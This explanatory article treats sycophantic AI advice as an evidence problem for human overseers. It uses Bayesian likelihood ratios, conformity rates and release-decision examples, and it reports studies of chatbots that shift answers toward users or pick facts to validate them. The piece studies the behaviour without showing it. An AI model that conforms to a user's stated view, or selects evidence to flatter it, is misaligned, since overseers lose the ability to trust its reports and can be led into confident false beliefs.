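# When to discount AI advice that confirms what you already believe

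## What it means to discount advice that agrees with you

Confirming advice supports a claim that its recipient already thinks is more likely true than false. For example, a doctor who suspects pneumonia receives confirming advice when a colleague reads the X-ray the same way. Philosophers and statisticians have long studied how much such agreement should count, because it is better evidence when both parties looked for themselves than when one copied the other. The question now comes up daily with AI systems, because many people consult them after forming a view, and the systems often lean toward the view the user has expressed.

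In the simplest case, a person, the overseer, must make a decision and answer for it, and an AI advises them. Suppose the overseer has to approve or block a software change and is 70% sure that it is safe. The overseer asks an AI whose own judgment on such matters is right 90% of the time, and the AI answers that the change is safe. How much the overseer's confidence should rise depends only on the evidence, and it can be calculated exactly once the overseer knows how the AI came to agree. Whether the added confidence matters for the decision is a separate question, since an overseer who was ready to approve at 70% will also approve at any higher figure. That depends on the consequences of a mistake and what else the overseer could do.

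### The independent adviser as a benchmark

Bayes' rule tells a person how to revise a probability in the light of new evidence. It is easiest to use with odds, which are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. The overseer's prior, the probability they give to the claim before hearing the advice, is 70%, so the prior odds are 7 to 3. In the odds form that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) sets out, the new odds are the old odds times a single number, the likelihood ratio:

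new odds = prior odds × (probability of the advice if the claim is true ÷ probability of the advice if the claim is false)

If the change is safe, an AI that is right 90% of the time answers "safe" with probability 0.9. If the change is unsafe, it answers "safe" only by mistake, with probability 0.1. The likelihood ratio is therefore 9. Multiplying the overseer's prior odds of 7 to 3 by 9 gives 21 to 1, or a probability of about 95% that the change is safe. Had the AI answered "unsafe", the ratio would have been one ninth, and the overseer's probability would have fallen to about 21%.

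The AI has to be accurate on safe changes and on unsafe changes, measured separately. Suppose nine in ten of the changes a team submits are safe, and an AI answers "safe" every time. It is right 90% of the time, but its answer carries no information because it would have said the same about an unsafe change. The likelihood ratio is 1, so the overseer should stay at 70%.

The figure of 9 also requires independence given the truth, meaning that once the actual state of the software is fixed, the overseer's opinion makes no difference to how likely the AI is to answer "safe". Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, a philosophical essay on how laypeople should choose between rival authorities, examines what happens without this independence. If an onlooker already knows that one person believes a claim, a second person's belief in it adds evidence only if the second is more likely to share the first's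 belief when it is true than when it is false. The devoted followers of a guru believe whatever the guru believes, true or false, so a thousand of them add no evidence, even though each is exactly as reliable as the guru. A follower who agrees with the guru only 80% of the time, or 40%, also adds nothing if that rate is the same for the guru's true and false beliefs. Goldman calls such a follower a "non-discriminating reflector". If the AI follows the overseer in this way, the likelihood ratio is again 1, however accurate the AI might have been if left to its own judgment.

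### Discounting, ignoring and reversing

Discounting an agreement means giving it less weight than agreement from an equally accurate independent adviser would deserve. In the software example, that means using a likelihood ratio of less than 9. The ratios of 3 and 1/3 below are only illustrations.

| How the overseer treats the answer "safe" | Likelihood ratio | New odds | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|
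| Full weight, as from an independent adviser | 9 | 21 to 1 | 95% |
| Discounted | 3 | 7 to 1 | 88% |
| Ignored | 1 | 7 to 3 | 70% |
| Counted as evidence against safety | 1/3 | 7 to 9 | 44% |

An overseer who discounts an AI's agreement still becomes more confident, but by less than if they took it at face value. Ignoring the agreement altogether is correct only if the AI would have agreed just as often had the overseer been wrong. People sometimes go further and treat suspiciously warm agreement as evidence against the claim. That would be right only if the AI answered "safe" more often about unsafe changes than about safe ones, and flattery alone does not produce this pattern. An AI that agrees with everybody is useless as a second opinion, but its "yes" is no reason for the overseer's confidence to fall below 70%.

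Discounting an agreement also differs from trusting the adviser less in general. An independent adviser who is 75% accurate would have a likelihood ratio of 3, the same as in the second row. But an overseer who simply treats the AI as 75% accurate will also take its warnings less seriously, and suspecting that the AI is too agreeable is no reason to do that.

### Sycophancy, automation bias, confirmation bias and overlap

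Sycophancy is an AI's tendency to move its answers toward what the user believes or wants to hear. Cheng and Reshidi (2026), in *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification*, illustrate it with two conversations about intermittent fasting. When one user hints that science backs the practice, the AI replies that the evidence is encouraging. When another hints that it is a fad, the AI praises the scepticism and says the case is weak. Cheng and Reshidi call an answer sycophantic if it is closer to the user's prior than the AI's own assessment is. In the software case, the AI's own reading of the code points to "unsafe", but it answers "safe" because the overseer mentioned leaning that way.

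The comparison with the AI's own assessment matters because some movement toward the user can be reasonable. *BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) points out that a user's opinion is evidence, which a rational adviser would take into account. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) accordingly faults the AI for giving a user's bare assertion more weight than the support behind it warrants. Other researchers use "sycophancy" more loosely. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) lists studies that counted agreement with false statements, but also studies that counted endorsement of a user's conduct in a quarrel, support for a user's politics, or failure to question how a user framed a problem. For an overseer with a factual question, agreement with false statements is the relevant measure.

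Automation bias is a fault in the overseer, who relies on a machine's output instead of finding and weighing the evidence themselves. For example, an overseer who meant to read the test log sees that the AI has called a change "safe" and approves it without opening the log. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA on simulated flying and similar tasks, classes this as a commission error, in which a person acts on a machine's directive without checking it against other available information. In an omission error, the person misses a problem because the machine failed to flag it. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to help human overseers stay aware of their tendency to over-rely on the output. According to Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, automation bias is the only psychological bias the Act names, although overseers are probably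 prone to others, and the legislative history does not explain the choice.

Confirmation bias is one of the biases the Act leaves out. Nickerson (1998), in *Confirmation Bias*, describes it as seeking or interpreting evidence in ways partial to what one already believes. An overseer with this bias who already believes a change is safe accepts "safe" from the AI at a glance, but would have gone through an "unsafe" line by line, looking for the AI's mistake. When the AI agrees, this overseer and one with automation bias both approve the change too readily. They differ only when the AI disagrees, because the overseer with automation bias then follows the AI and blocks the change, while the overseer with confirmation bias dismisses the warning.

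Overlap is the share of the adviser's evidence that the overseer already has, and it can occur without anyone being at fault. Suppose the overseer's 70% comes from a test report, and the AI reads only that report. Even if both read it competently and in good faith, their agreement is little evidence of anything except that the overseer probably did not misread the report. Goldman similarly argues that a rumour does not become more credible when more people repeat it, if they all accepted it uncritically from the same source.

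Overlap can occur even when an AI does its job well. Suppose the AI's own reading of the code supports 90%, and it reasonably combines this with the overseer's stated 70% to report 95%. The overseer should adopt that figure, because it already includes their opinion. If they instead treat the AI's odds of 21 to 1 as fresh evidence and multiply them by their own 7 to 3, they count their opinion twice and arrive at 49 to 1, or 98%.

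Sycophancy and overlap are reasons to discount an AI's agreement because they lower the likelihood ratio. Automation bias and confirmation bias distort how the overseer uses the AI's answer without changing its value as evidence, so the remedy is for overseers to change their own checking habits. Even an unbiased overseer can still be misled by a sycophantic AI. Batista and Griffiths (2026) show mathematically in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* that when an AI picks examples to fit the user's current hypothesis, a perfectly rational user who mistakes them for a fair sample will become increasingly confident without getting any closer to the truth.

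### Why expected agreement can still carry full weight

Under Bayes' rule, an answer you expected is weak evidence for a claim if it would have been likely even if the claim were false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example in which heart attacks always cause both severe chest pain and shortness of breath. The chest pain is much better evidence of a heart attack because it is the rarer symptom, while many people have shortness of breath without having a heart attack.

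Advice can be predictable because the AI would answer "safe" about almost anything. It can also be predictable because the claim is probably true and the adviser is good at spotting the truth, in which case the predictability does not lower the advice's likelihood ratio. For example, the independent adviser with 90% accuracy agrees half the time with an overseer who is right half the time. It agrees 66% of the time (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1) with an overseer who is right 70% of the time, and 86% of the time with one who is right 95% of the time. The adviser is the same in all three cases, and its agreement has a likelihood ratio of 9 in each.

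Goldman, who credits the philosopher Richard Jeffrey with the point, notes that any two sources with even slight reliability will agree more often than chance because both respond to the same facts. Better information can increase agreement. Cheng and Reshidi observe that a truthful source with perfect information agrees with the prior more often than a truthful but noisy one, because the answer the prior favours is more likely to be true. In the software example, a perfect adviser would agree with the overseer 70% of the time, and one with 90% accuracy would agree 66% of the time.

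The more confident the overseer already is, the less room there is for advice to raise that confidence. An overseer who starts at 95% and hears an independent "safe" rises to about 99.4%, a gain of about four points, while the overseer who started at 70% gained twenty-five. The advice was equally strong in both cases, since it multiplied the odds by nine each time.

Any reason to discount the advice must therefore lie in how the agreement came about. Goldman describes two ways a second opinion can carry weight of its own. It can be formed independently of the first, as with two eyewitnesses or two separate experiments. An AI that tests the software without knowing the overseer's view would be in this position. Alternatively, the second person can hear the first one's reasons, look for objections the first never considered, find answers to them, and only then agree. So an AI's agreement can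 still add weight after it has read the overseer's reasoning, provided it would have objected to a bad argument.

The same true sentence can deserve different weights depending on how an AI selected it. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) models a chatbot that has two facts bearing on a yes-or-no question, each with a 60% chance of pointing to the right answer, and passes one of them to the user. If the chatbot picks at random, a fact that supports the user's view has a likelihood ratio of 0.6 ÷ 0.4, or 1.5. If it tells only the truth but passes on a supporting fact whenever it has one, the ratio falls to about 1.3, because it will have at least one with probability 0.84 if the user is right and 0.64 if the user is wrong. If it invents a supporting fact when it has none, the ratio is 1. The user may read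 identical words in all three cases, and a user who thinks the chatbot is impartial will give them a weight of 1.5 every time.

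## When agreement can change a decision

An overseer whose confidence rises from 70% to 95% has learned something but may still make the same decision. Decision theorists measure the practical worth of advice by its value of information, which is how much the expected payoff increases when someone decides after receiving a signal instead of before. A signal is anything that bears on the question, such as a test result or an AI's answer. The expected payoff is the average of the possible payoffs, weighted by their probabilities.

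Overseers usually know something already, so the relevant quantity is what the advice adds to that knowledge. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, call it the marginal value of the AI's information. If H is what the human knows and A is the AI's advice, then:

v(A|H) = v(A,H) − v(H)

Here v(H) is the value of the human's information alone, and v(A,H) is the value of that information combined with the AI's advice. Both values assume the best possible use of the information. Amin and colleagues work with expected losses instead of payoffs, which changes only the sign.

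The marginal value can differ greatly from v(A), the AI's value to someone with no information of their own. Amin and colleagues prove that the ratio between the two can take any value from zero upward. An AI that reads the same X-ray as an expert may help a layperson a great deal and the expert hardly at all, so its accuracy on a benchmark is a poor guide to how much it will help a particular overseer. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making* with online participants, some of whom had help from an AI. The AI that had more to add to people's own judgments improved their decisions more.

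### The same advice under two sets of stakes

Suppose the overseer is still 70% sure that a software change is safe and can ask an honest, independent AI adviser that is 90% accurate. Releasing a safe change is worth 1, and holding a change back is worth 0. The two cases below differ only in the loss from releasing an unsafe change.

In Case 1, an unsafe release has a payoff of −1. Without advice, releasing has an expected payoff of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.40, so the overseer releases. If they ask the AI first, it answers "safe" 66% of the time, and they release as planned. The other 34% of the time it answers "unsafe", their confidence that the change is safe falls to 21%, and they hold it back. These warnings stop an unsafe release in 27% of all cases (0.3 × 0.9) and needlessly block a safe one in 7% (0.7 × 0.1). Asking is therefore worth 0.27 − 0.07 = 0.20, and all of that value comes from the cases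 where the AI disagrees.

In Case 2, an unsafe release has a value of −4. If p is the overseer's confidence that the change is safe, releasing is worth p − 4(1 − p), which is positive only when p is above 80%. At 70% the overseer holds back, and a warning would only confirm that choice. But if the AI answers "safe", their confidence rises to 95% and they release. They release a safe change in 63% of all cases and an unsafe one in 3%, so asking is worth 0.63 − 4 × 0.03 = 0.51, and this time all of that value comes from agreement.

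| | Case 1: unsafe release costs 1 | Case 2: unsafe release costs 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence needed to release | 50% | 80% |
| Choice without advice | Release (0.40) | Hold back (0) |
| Choice after "safe" | Release | Release |
| Choice after "unsafe" | Hold back | Hold back |
| Expected payoff with advice | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| Value of asking | 0.20 | 0.51 |
| Answer that changes the choice | "Unsafe" | "Safe" |

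Even when the stakes are high, agreement can change a decision only when the overseer's confidence starts below the level that the decision requires. An overseer who faced the stakes of Case 2 but started at 85% would release without asking, and only a warning could change that.

An overseer may be so confident that neither answer from the AI would change the decision. In Case 1, an overseer who starts out 95% sure would still be 68% sure after hearing "unsafe" and would release anyway, so the AI's opinion is worth nothing to that overseer. Only an adviser who was right more than 95% of the time could change the decision.

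When only warnings can change a decision, an AI system can show its warnings without showing when it agrees. *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening* describes a simulation of such a system. The system passed suspicious and uncertain scans to a radiologist without revealing how the AI had classified them, and a "safety net" warned about scans that the AI had classified as suspicious with high confidence. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* reports a German study of more than 460,000 women that also used a safety net.

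### Good's theorem and its conditions

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that free information never lowers the expected payoff of an ideal reasoner. The proof, which Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, sets out, compares two ways of choosing:

- Deciding first: choose the one act with the highest expected payoff, averaged over all the answers that might have come.
- Asking first: for each possible answer, choose the act with the highest expected payoff given that answer, then average over the answers.

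Someone who asks first could still choose the same act whatever the answer, so on average they can't do worse than if they hadn't asked. They do better on average unless a single act is best after every answer. In *Don't Look Now*, Ahmed and Salow compare this to tax policy. If each US state adopts whichever tax regime gives its residents the highest total income, the national total will be at least as high as under any uniform regime.

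Others saw this before Good. Skyrms found a version in unpublished notes that the philosopher Frank Ramsey wrote in the 1920s, and Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, points to another in a 1931 paper by Hosiasson.

The theorem concerns averages, so good advice can still lead to a worse result in a particular case, as it does for the 7% of changes that the AI wrongly blocks in Case 1. The theorem also requires the information to be free in every sense, including time and missed opportunities. In Case 1, an overseer should not consult the AI if the loss from doing so exceeds 0.20.

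Asking also must not change what is being asked about. Skyrms illustrates this with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry. He lights it to check, so when the time comes to use it, he is sure that it is dry, but it has already burned.

The most important condition for AI advice is that the overseer interprets the answer correctly. Suppose that in Case 2 the AI answers "safe" about everything, and the overseer mistakes it for an honest adviser with 90% accuracy. They release every change, although the true probability of safety is still 70%, and lose 0.5 on average. They would have lost nothing if they had not asked. For squared error and similar measures of loss, Amin and colleagues express the actual gain from advice as its marginal value minus a penalty for misusing it. The advice does harm if the penalty exceeds the marginal value, for instance because the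 overseer counts shared evidence twice.

Interpreting the answers correctly requires knowing how they come about. Eichberger and Pasichnichenko (2025), in *Value of Partial Information*, note that the classical analysis assumes this knowledge, and study people who have only part of it. *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that the theorem can also fail under several proposed rules for making decisions when beliefs are too vague to express as exact probabilities.

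Ahmed and Salow describe a stranger exception. A clock has a single hand that can point in 60 directions, and a glance locates it only to within one position. You can pay 60 cents to bet on whether the position is odd or even, and you win a dollar if you are right. If the hand is at 53, a glance leaves 52, 53 and 54 open. Two of the three are even, so you bet on even and lose. The same thing happens wherever the hand points, so it would be better not to look. Philosophers disagree about whether this correctly describes what a glance tells you. Ahmed and Salow replace the advice to look before you leap with the narrower rule "make your act depend on the answer to a question", so looking is worthwhile only when it lets you do that.

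### Comparing advisers

The mathematician David Blackwell worked out when one source of information is at least as good as another for every ideal reasoner, whatever their prior and stakes. *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that this is so exactly when someone could reproduce the second source's answers by randomly garbling those of the first. Adding noise to a signal can therefore never raise its value, as *Multi-agent decision making* (2026) also concludes. An AI that sometimes agrees regardless of its own judgment garbles its advice in this way, so its conformity can only lower the advice's value or leave it unchanged.

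Many pairs of advisers have no such ranking. One example is the AI that is right 90% of the time and a stricter one that never approves an unsafe change but also rejects half of the safe ones. In Case 1 the strict AI is worthless, because it warns so often that a warning lowers the overseer's confidence that the change is safe only to 54%, which is still enough to release. In Case 2 it is worth 0.35, less than the first AI's 0.51. But if the loss from an unsafe release is 20, the first AI is worth only 0.03, while the strict one is still worth 0.35 because it never approves an unsafe change.

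A strict adviser's agreement is valuable because it is hard to get. Similarly, *When biased advice is a good thing* (Myers, 1998) argues that in foreign policy, an unexpected recommendation from a biased adviser can alert a leader to a proposal's dangers in a way that a neutral adviser's cannot.

### When two weak signals are enough together

In medicine, two signals that are each too weak to justify treatment can justify it when they agree. Amin and colleagues imagine a disease that affects 0.1% of people. A doctor and an AI each detect 70% of those who have it and wrongly flag 1% of those who do not, and their errors are independent.

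Out of a million people, 1,000 have the disease, and the doctor flags 700 of them. The doctor also flags about 9,990 healthy people, so someone the doctor flags has a 6.5% chance of being ill. Of the people the doctor flags, the AI also flags 490 of the 700 who are ill and about 100 of the 9,990 who are healthy. Someone flagged by both has an 83.1% chance of being ill.

If treatment requires a probability of 50%, neither the doctor's flag nor the AI's can justify it alone. Each has almost no value without the other, but the AI's flag adds a lot once the doctor has flagged the patient. The AI's flag agrees with the doctor's, but it does not confirm what the doctor believes, since at 6.5% the doctor still thinks the patient is probably healthy. In Case 2, by contrast, the overseer already thinks the change is probably safe and needs more confidence to act on that belief.

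*Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration* (Guo, Hartline and colleagues, 2024) gives an extreme example of how one signal's value can depend on another. Two sources each produce a random 0 or 1, and the question is whether the digits differ. Answering it requires both digits, because one alone gives no information about whether they differ.

### Is confirming advice worthless?

Agreement can change a decision, so it can be worth asking someone who will probably agree with you. Case 1 may seem to suggest otherwise, because advice that changes no action has no value, and you might expect to act the same way if the advice only confirms what you already believed.

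Agreement leaves the overseer favouring the same claim, but more strongly. This can change their decision, because some actions require more confidence than thinking a claim is more likely true than false. As in Case 2, a person who thinks a change is probably safe may still be right to hold it back, and agreement can then make them confident enough to go ahead.

Advice that changes no action today can also matter later. Frankel and Kamenica (2019), in *Quantifying Information and Uncertainty*, point out that their measure values each piece of news in isolation, although other news can change that value. Suppose the AI tells the overseer in Case 1 "safe", and before the release a second independent adviser with the same accuracy says "unsafe". The two answers cancel out, so the overseer returns to 70% confidence that the change is safe and releases it. Without the AI's answer, the second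 adviser's warning would have lowered that confidence to 21%, and the overseer would have held the change back.

The value of asking is different from the value of a particular answer once you have heard it, and the conclusion about whom to ask also depends on confusing the two. In Case 1 the answer "safe" is worth nothing, while "unsafe" is worth about 0.59. The overseer does not know in advance which answer will come, but the chance of "unsafe" is 0.34, so asking is worth 0.34 × 0.59, or 0.20. Frankel and Kamenica interpret the value of an answer as the most a person could have paid for it without regretting the purchase. An overseer who pays 0.10 and hears "safe" may therefore regret paying, but was right to ask because asking was worth 0.20.

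The strength of evidence also differs from its value for a decision. An honest "safe" has a likelihood ratio of 9 in both cases, but its value is zero in Case 1 and about 0.77 in Case 2. For a choice between two actions, Frankel and Kamenica show that news has value only if it moves a person's belief across the threshold at which they would switch actions. The value then grows with the distance between the new belief and the threshold. If the threshold is 50%, news that moves someone to 90% is very valuable if they started at 49% but has no value if they started at 51%.

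### Decisions of degree

Some decisions have no single threshold. Suppose the overseer chooses what share of users will receive the change first. The ideal share is 100% if the change is safe and 0% if it is unsafe, and the loss is the square of the gap between the chosen share and the ideal. The best choice then equals the overseer's confidence that the change is safe, which is 70% before the advice, 95% after "safe" and 21% after "unsafe".

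Frankel and Kamenica show that with this kind of loss, the value of news is the square of how far it moves the estimate. A warning is therefore worth about 0.24 because it moves the overseer's estimate further, but agreement now always has some value, here about 0.06.

The same calculation applies when the overseer has to report their confidence and someone later scores the report by its squared error (the Brier score). Reporting 95% instead of 70% improves the expected score even if the overseer's own decision stays the same. It may also change someone else's decision. For example, a manager who requires 90% confidence would accept a report of 95% but turn down one of 70%.

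Weak agreement can also add up until the overseer has reason to stop checking. Suppose the overseer in Case 2 searches for faults, and each hour of searching has a 20% chance of exposing a fault if there is one. An hour in which the overseer finds nothing is weak agreement, with a likelihood ratio of only 1 ÷ 0.8, or 1.25. But after three such hours the overseer is 82% sure and can stop searching and release.

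*Optimal Dynamic Allocation of Attention* (Che and Mierendorff, 2018) shows which kind of check is best when checking takes time and money. Someone who is almost certain should act at once. Someone who is fairly sure should consult a source that usually supports their view but occasionally proves it wrong, as the search for faults does, because it soon leads to a decision. If checking takes little time and money, someone who is very unsure should look for conclusive proof of the view they lean toward, such as proof that the software is correct. This takes longer, but they never act before they know the truth.

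Confirmation becomes even more useful when the decision-maker can design the source. *Optimal Dynamic Information Acquisition* (Zhong, 2022) models a person who can choose any stream of information, at a running cost that depends on how informative it is. The best choice in this model is a signal that arrives at random times, confirms what the person already believes and is precise enough to act on immediately.

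### When a rule requires agreement

Some organisations require a second party to agree before a decision can go ahead. In HIV testing, for example, the WHO (2023) describes one strategy that requires two consecutive positive results for a diagnosis and another that requires three. When fewer than 5% of tests are positive, two positive results are a much less reliable sign of infection, but three remain reliable.

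Under such a rule, the AI's agreement affects the decision however little evidence it provides. Suppose a company with the stakes of Case 1 releases nothing unless the AI answers "safe". An overseer who is 70% sure loses nothing, since they would have followed the AI's warnings anyway. An overseer who is 95% sure would do better to release without asking, so the rule lowers their expected payoff from 0.90 to 0.85. An AI that approved everything would also satisfy the rule, and every release would still require its approval even though that approval provided no information.

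## How much weight agreement deserves from an adviser that may conform

An AI that approves everything provides no information, while approval from an independent AI with 90% accuracy multiplies the overseer's odds that a change is safe by nine. Many advisers fall between the two, depending on their conformity rate, c, the probability that the AI agrees with the overseer regardless of its own judgment. When c is between 0 and 1, an overseer who hears "safe" can't tell whether the AI judged the change safe or simply repeated their view.

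### The likelihood ratio of agreement

Suppose the overseer has mentioned thinking that the change is safe. With probability c, the AI conforms and answers "safe". With probability 1 − c, it reports its own judgment, which is right with probability a. The chance of hearing "safe" is therefore c + (1 − c)a if the change is safe, and c + (1 − c)(1 − a) if it is unsafe. Dividing the first by the second gives the likelihood ratio:

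likelihood ratio of agreement = [c + (1 − c)a] ÷ [c + (1 − c)(1 − a)]

The AI answers "unsafe" only if it does not conform and its own judgment is "unsafe". The chance of this is (1 − c)(1 − a) if the change is safe and (1 − c)a if it is unsafe. The factor 1 − c cancels:

likelihood ratio of disagreement = (1 − a) ÷ a

For an AI with 90% accuracy and an overseer who starts at 70%, the formulas give these results:

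| Conformity rate | How often the AI answers "safe" | Likelihood ratio of "safe" | Confidence after "safe" | Confidence after "unsafe" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 66% | 9 | 95% | 21% |
| 0.5 | 83% | 1.73 | 80% | 21% |
| 0.8 | 93% | 1.20 | 74% | 21% |
| 1 | 100% | 1 | 70% | Never happens |

Even a little conformity makes agreement much weaker evidence. An honest AI approves 90% of safe changes and 10% of unsafe ones, so its agreement has a likelihood ratio of 9. A conformity rate of 0.1 nearly doubles the approval rate for unsafe changes, to 19%, but raises the rate for safe changes only to 91%, so the ratio falls to 4.8.

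A more accurate AI does not solve the problem. If the AI's own judgment were always right, the likelihood ratio of its agreement would be 1 ÷ c, so at a conformity rate of 0.5 no adviser's agreement can more than double the odds. At that rate, raising accuracy from 90% to 100% would increase the ratio only from 1.73 to 2, while cutting conformity to 0.1 and keeping accuracy at 90% would increase it to 4.8.

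### Why disagreement keeps its full weight

Conformity makes warnings rarer but no less reliable. If the AI conforms 80% of the time, it answers "unsafe" about 7% of the time instead of 34%, but each warning still comes from a judgment that is right 90% of the time. Its agreements do become less reliable, because some are sincere and others are automatic.

Agreement can become almost worthless while disagreement stays as strong as ever. One way to check this result is to average the overseer's possible new confidence levels, weighting each by its probability. The average has to equal the original 70%, because an overseer who expected to become more confident after asking should already be more confident. At a conformity rate of 0.8, there is a 93.2% chance that confidence rises by 3.6 points and a 6.8% chance that it falls by 49.4 points. Multiplying each change by its probability gives about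 3.4 points in both cases, so the rise and fall cancel. With no conformity, a 66% chance of a 25-point rise balances a 34% chance of the same 49.4-point fall.

Yudkowsky's essay *Conservation of Expected Evidence* states the general rule that a high chance of weak evidence in one direction must balance a low chance of strong evidence in the other. So an overseer who expects the AI to agree almost regardless of the truth learns little when it does. The essay's example of breaking the rule is a priest's 1631 account of witch trials, in which a good life and a bad life both counted as proof of guilt. An overseer makes the same mistake by counting the AI's answer of "safe" as support and dismissing "unsafe" as a glitch.

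The asymmetry holds only if the AI never pretends to disagree. Cheng and Reshidi show that some advisers have reasons to exaggerate their differences with the user, so their dissent should count for less too. If an AI with 90% accuracy answered "unsafe" half the time regardless of its judgment, and otherwise reported its judgment, a warning would lower the overseer's confidence only to 57%, while "safe" would still raise it to 95%.

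### What conformity costs in the two payoff cases

In Case 1, an unsafe release causes a loss of 1, and the overseer would release without asking. In Case 2, the loss is 4, and the overseer needs to be more than 80% sure that the release is safe. Conformity reduces the value of asking in both cases, but much faster in Case 2.

| Conformity rate | Value of asking in Case 1 | Value of asking in Case 2 |
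|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.51 |
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.005 |
| 0.8 | 0.04 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

All the value in Case 1 comes from warnings. Conformity removes a share c of them, which leaves a value of 0.20 × (1 − c). When the AI conforms, the overseer releases a change they would have released anyway, so they are no worse off than if they had not asked.

In Case 2, the automatic approvals do harm because the overseer releases changes that would otherwise have been held back. Releasing a change that is only 70% likely to be safe loses 0.50 on average. The value of acting on the AI's agreement is therefore 0.51 × (1 − c) − 0.50 × c, which reaches zero when c is just above one half. Beyond that point, the overseer should hold the change back whatever the AI answers, so there is no reason to ask.

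The overseer also needs to know more about the AI in Case 2 than in Case 1. In Case 1, the overseer should release after "safe" and hold back after "unsafe" at any conformity rate, so accepting every agreement without discounting it loses nothing. The rate matters only for deciding whether the question is worth asking. In Case 2, an overseer who accepts agreement without discounting it from an AI with a conformity rate of 0.8 will release 93% of changes and lose 0.30 on average.

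The pattern reverses for an AI that disagrees too readily. The AI that answers "unsafe" half the time regardless has no value in Case 1, because its warnings leave the overseer at 57% and they release anyway. In Case 2 its value is about 0.26, because its approvals, though rare, always reflect its actual assessment. *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation* (2018) compared advisers by simulating how much an ideal Bayesian would learn from each. An adviser biased against the person's own leaning was the most informative, scoring 15.78, compared with 14.74 for an unbiased adviser and 14.63 for one who shared the person's bias. Those scores are averages over many levels of initial confidence, so they do not show which adviser is best for a particular decision.

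### When the conformity rate is unknown

An overseer rarely knows c. For a single answer, they can use their average estimate of it, because the probability of hearing "safe" increases linearly with c. If they think the AI is equally likely to be fully honest (c = 0) or to agree with everything (c = 1), the average is 0.5. Agreement then has a likelihood ratio of 1.73 and raises their confidence to 80%.

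Averaging the two likelihood ratios, 9 and 1, gives 5, which would raise the overseer's confidence too far, to 92%, because it ignores that the agreement is also evidence about the AI. A yes-man always agrees and an honest AI agrees only 66% of the time, so after hearing "safe" the overseer should think it 60% likely that they are dealing with a yes-man.

Plausible values of c cover a wide range. Shapira and colleagues measured how often models switched to an answer the user suggested when it conflicted with their own. Claude Opus 5 switched 21% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 78% of the time. If two equally accurate advisers in the software example conformed at those rates, agreement would raise the overseer's confidence to 88% with the first adviser and 74% with the second. In Case 2, only the 88% confidence would justify a release.

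Opus 5, the less deferential model, adopted the suggestion only 27% of the time even when it came from a source described as reliable, while Sonnet 5 did so 98% of the time. An AI may therefore have a low conformity rate partly because it is slow to learn from anything in the conversation, including facts that the overseer knows and it doesn't.

Over a series of questions, it matters whether the AI's conformity varies from one answer to the next or is fixed. Philosophers of science have debated a similar question about how to model measuring instruments. Bovens and Hartmann (2002), in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, analysed how far results from imperfect instruments confirm a hypothesis. Claveau, in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, objected that their model treats unreliable sources as giving random answers, and modelled them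 as systematically biased instead.

An AI with an average conformity rate of 0.5 might be either always honest or always a yes-man. In that case, a single "unsafe" proves that it is honest, and its later agreements deserve the full ratio of 9. If it instead conforms at random on half of all questions, an "unsafe" is no evidence about whether its next answer will be honest, and later agreements still deserve a ratio of only 1.73.

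Chandra and colleagues simulated 100-round conversations in which an ideally rational user had to infer both the facts and how often the chatbot conformed. The user started at 50% confidence on a question and voiced an opinion each round. The chatbot then either validated that opinion or reported a randomly chosen fact. Users who assumed the chatbot was impartial often reached 99% confidence in a falsehood, and half did when it always validated them. Users who knew it might be sycophantic made this mistake far less often.

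Awareness did not remove the risk entirely. When the true conformity rate was between 0.1 and 0.5, the informed users still became 99% sure of a falsehood more often than users of an impartial chatbot. At higher rates the risk fell, because the flattery was easy to detect and users stayed close to their original 50%. Moderate conformity was more dangerous because the chatbot was informative often enough for users to keep listening. Some such errors are unavoidable, since even a perfectly calibrated person who is 99% sure will be wrong one time in a hundred.

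### An adviser that yields only when it is unsure

The formula assumes that the AI is equally likely to conform whether or not it is sure. An AI that conforms only when it is unsure is a better adviser. Suppose an AI is confident about half of all changes, with 99% accuracy on those, and unsure about the rest, with 81% accuracy. Its overall accuracy is still 90%. If it always conforms when unsure and never when confident, its average conformity rate is 0.5.

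This AI dissents only when it is confident, so its dissent is much stronger evidence than dissent from an AI that conforms at random at the same average rate. Hearing "unsafe" lowers the overseer's confidence from 70% to 2%, instead of to 21%. Its agreement is also slightly stronger evidence, raising confidence to 82% instead of 80%. Asking this AI is worth 0.145 in Case 1 and 0.09 in Case 2, compared with 0.10 and 0.005 for the AI that conforms at random.

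An AI that yields when unsure can even be more useful than an honest AI that answers only yes or no. In Case 1, an overseer who starts out 95% sure would release the change despite the honest AI's warning, but a warning from the AI that yields when unsure lowers their confidence to 16%, so they hold the change back. This is consistent with Blackwell's result that adding noise never makes a signal more valuable, because this AI's choice to warn or yield depends on how sure it is, which the honest AI's yes or no leaves out. An honest AI that stated its confidence would be at least as useful.

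Wing Suen (2004) argues in *The Self-Perpetuation of Biased Beliefs* that it makes sense for someone who already leans toward an action to prefer like-minded advisers. Only strong contrary evidence can overcome a strong prior, so an adviser who recommends the alternative on slight grounds is of little use to them. But most of the advice they then receive will reinforce what they already believe. Suen concludes that this can polarise opinion, and that the resulting bias can become permanent if information is costly.

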